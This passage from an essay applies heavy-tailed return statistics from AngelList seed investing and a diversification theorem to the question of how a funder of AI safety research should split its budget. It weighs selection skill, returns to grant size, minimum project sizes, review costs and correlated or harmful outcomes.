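Othman assumed that fund managers charge 10% of the capital plus 20% of the portfolio's overall profit, while investors in the whole market pay AngelList 20% of the gain on each successful investment. He concluded that only a fund in the top quarter beats the market.

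Before fees, a random ten-company portfolio still has the same expected return as one holding all 1,808, because every investment appears in the same number of possible ten-company portfolios. Most of these portfolios return less than the market, but a few return far more. The best of 50,000 random portfolios typically returned about 19 times the money invested.

Nor does the result require an infinite mean, since the fitted exponent was about 1.3. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent α between one and two, the chance that a large portfolio's average falls below the true mean approaches 1/α, or 77% at 1.3. This limit does not depend on the number of investments, which may be why Othman got similar percentages for other portfolio sizes. (Portfolios of more than 100 companies were an exception, because management fees kept them consistently below the market.)

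Real investors' results show the same benefit from spreading money across many companies. Koh and Othman found that almost 90% of AngelList investors with at least 90 companies had gains on paper, compared with fewer than half of those with three or fewer. This is a good reason for a cautious investor to spread money, but it isn't evidence about the exponent, because any distribution in which most investments lose money and a few gain a lot would produce the same pattern.

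### How much skill makes selection worthwhile

AngelList's advice went further in 2019, when Othman announced the growth model with an infinite mean and recommended investing in every credible seed deal. He reported that in ten-year simulations, fewer than 10% of investors beat such an index, even if they had some skill. In the interview with Kauffman Fellows, he said that any selective policy without perfect foresight will eventually do worse than indexing. AngelList published a later article on the subject, *The Impossibility of “Indexing” Seed*, in September 2026.

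The claim about selective policies is about the long run. If payoffs have an infinite mean, a selective investor will eventually miss a success larger than everything before it, but could still be ahead of the index most of the time.

Suppose a funder rejects nine-tenths of all proposals and divides the budget equally among the rest. If the mean payoff is finite and nearly all the value comes from large successes, this raises the average payoff in the long run as long as the accepted tenth contains more than a tenth of those successes. With a tail exponent of 0.7, the mean is infinite, and the accepted tenth has to contain more than a fifth of the large successes (0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.2) to raise the typical average payoff, because the funder also loses some of the benefit of spreading the budget over many projects. The required share is twice as high in this case, but a moderately skilled funder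 could still reach it.

The calculation assumes that the funder recognises successes of every size equally well. If the most valuable ideas look the strangest, reviewers may reject them. Selection could then do harm in any regime, and the harm would be greatest where the tail is heaviest.

### When the money buys research

An investor who buys half as many shares gets half the payoff, but a research team with half the money may produce much less than half as much, or nearly as much as before. Suppose a project's payoff grows as its funding to the power b. With a tail exponent of 0.7, spreading a budget over more projects still raises the typical total as long as b is below 1/0.7, or 1.43, so concentrating it is better only if doubling a grant multiplies the project's payoff by more than 2.7. With a finite mean, concentrating the budget gives the higher expected total if doubling a grant more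 than doubles the payoff.

Evidence on b for safety research would therefore be useful even if nobody could estimate the exponent, because if b is below one, spreading money over many projects is better in both cases. Among finished patents in the European survey, doubling the work on a patent raised its value by only about 3%. This would be a strong argument for many small projects, except that the comparison leaves out any teams that ran out of money before finishing a patent.

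Even for startups, investors cannot always put in as much as they want. In *The Truth About Check Sizing*, Othman (2025) analysed more than 15,000 seed investments and found that the smaller ones did better. He suggests that founders of the most sought-after companies limited how much each investor could put in. He also found that investors showed no consistent skill in deciding how much to invest. A research funder may face a similar limit if the best teams already have enough money or cannot hire quickly.

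Many research projects also have a minimum size. If a project needs at least $1 million, a budget of $10 million pays for 10 projects rather than 50. At an exponent of 0.7, the median of the average payoff would be about 9.5 instead of 21. At 1.3, the expected payoff would not change.

Review costs have a similar effect. Suppose each grant costs $20,000 to assess and manage. With a budget of $10 million, a funder would spend $1 million of it on these costs for 50 grants and $100,000 for 5, so making 50 grants leaves about 9% less for research. At an exponent of 0.7, that loss is small compared with the gain from roughly tripling the typical payoff. At 1.3, making 50 grants lowers the expected payoff by 9%, and the only benefit is less variability.

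Independence is a more serious problem, although the theorem does allow projects to fail together. Chen and colleagues prove it for projects that yield nothing unless some event occurs, such as a technical breakthrough. The events must be equally likely and the sizes of the payoffs must be independent, but the events can depend on one another in any way. So even if fifty safety projects all rested on the same assumption about how future AI will work, spreading funding across them would still be better at an exponent of one or less.

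If ten teams discover the same method, the world gets its value only once, so their payoffs can't be added together. Fifty projects that pursue only five distinct ideas are closer to five draws than to fifty, although each idea has a better chance of success. To get the benefit the theorem describes, a funder would have to spread money across different ideas, not just across more grantees.

The theorem also assumes that payoffs are gains. If the harm from safety projects had a tail exponent of one or less, and so an infinite mean, the same inequality would make concentrating the funding safer, because 50 small projects would be more likely than 5 large ones to cause more than any given amount of harm. If both the benefits and the harms had such heavy tails, a funder could not use the theorem to choose between the two portfolios.
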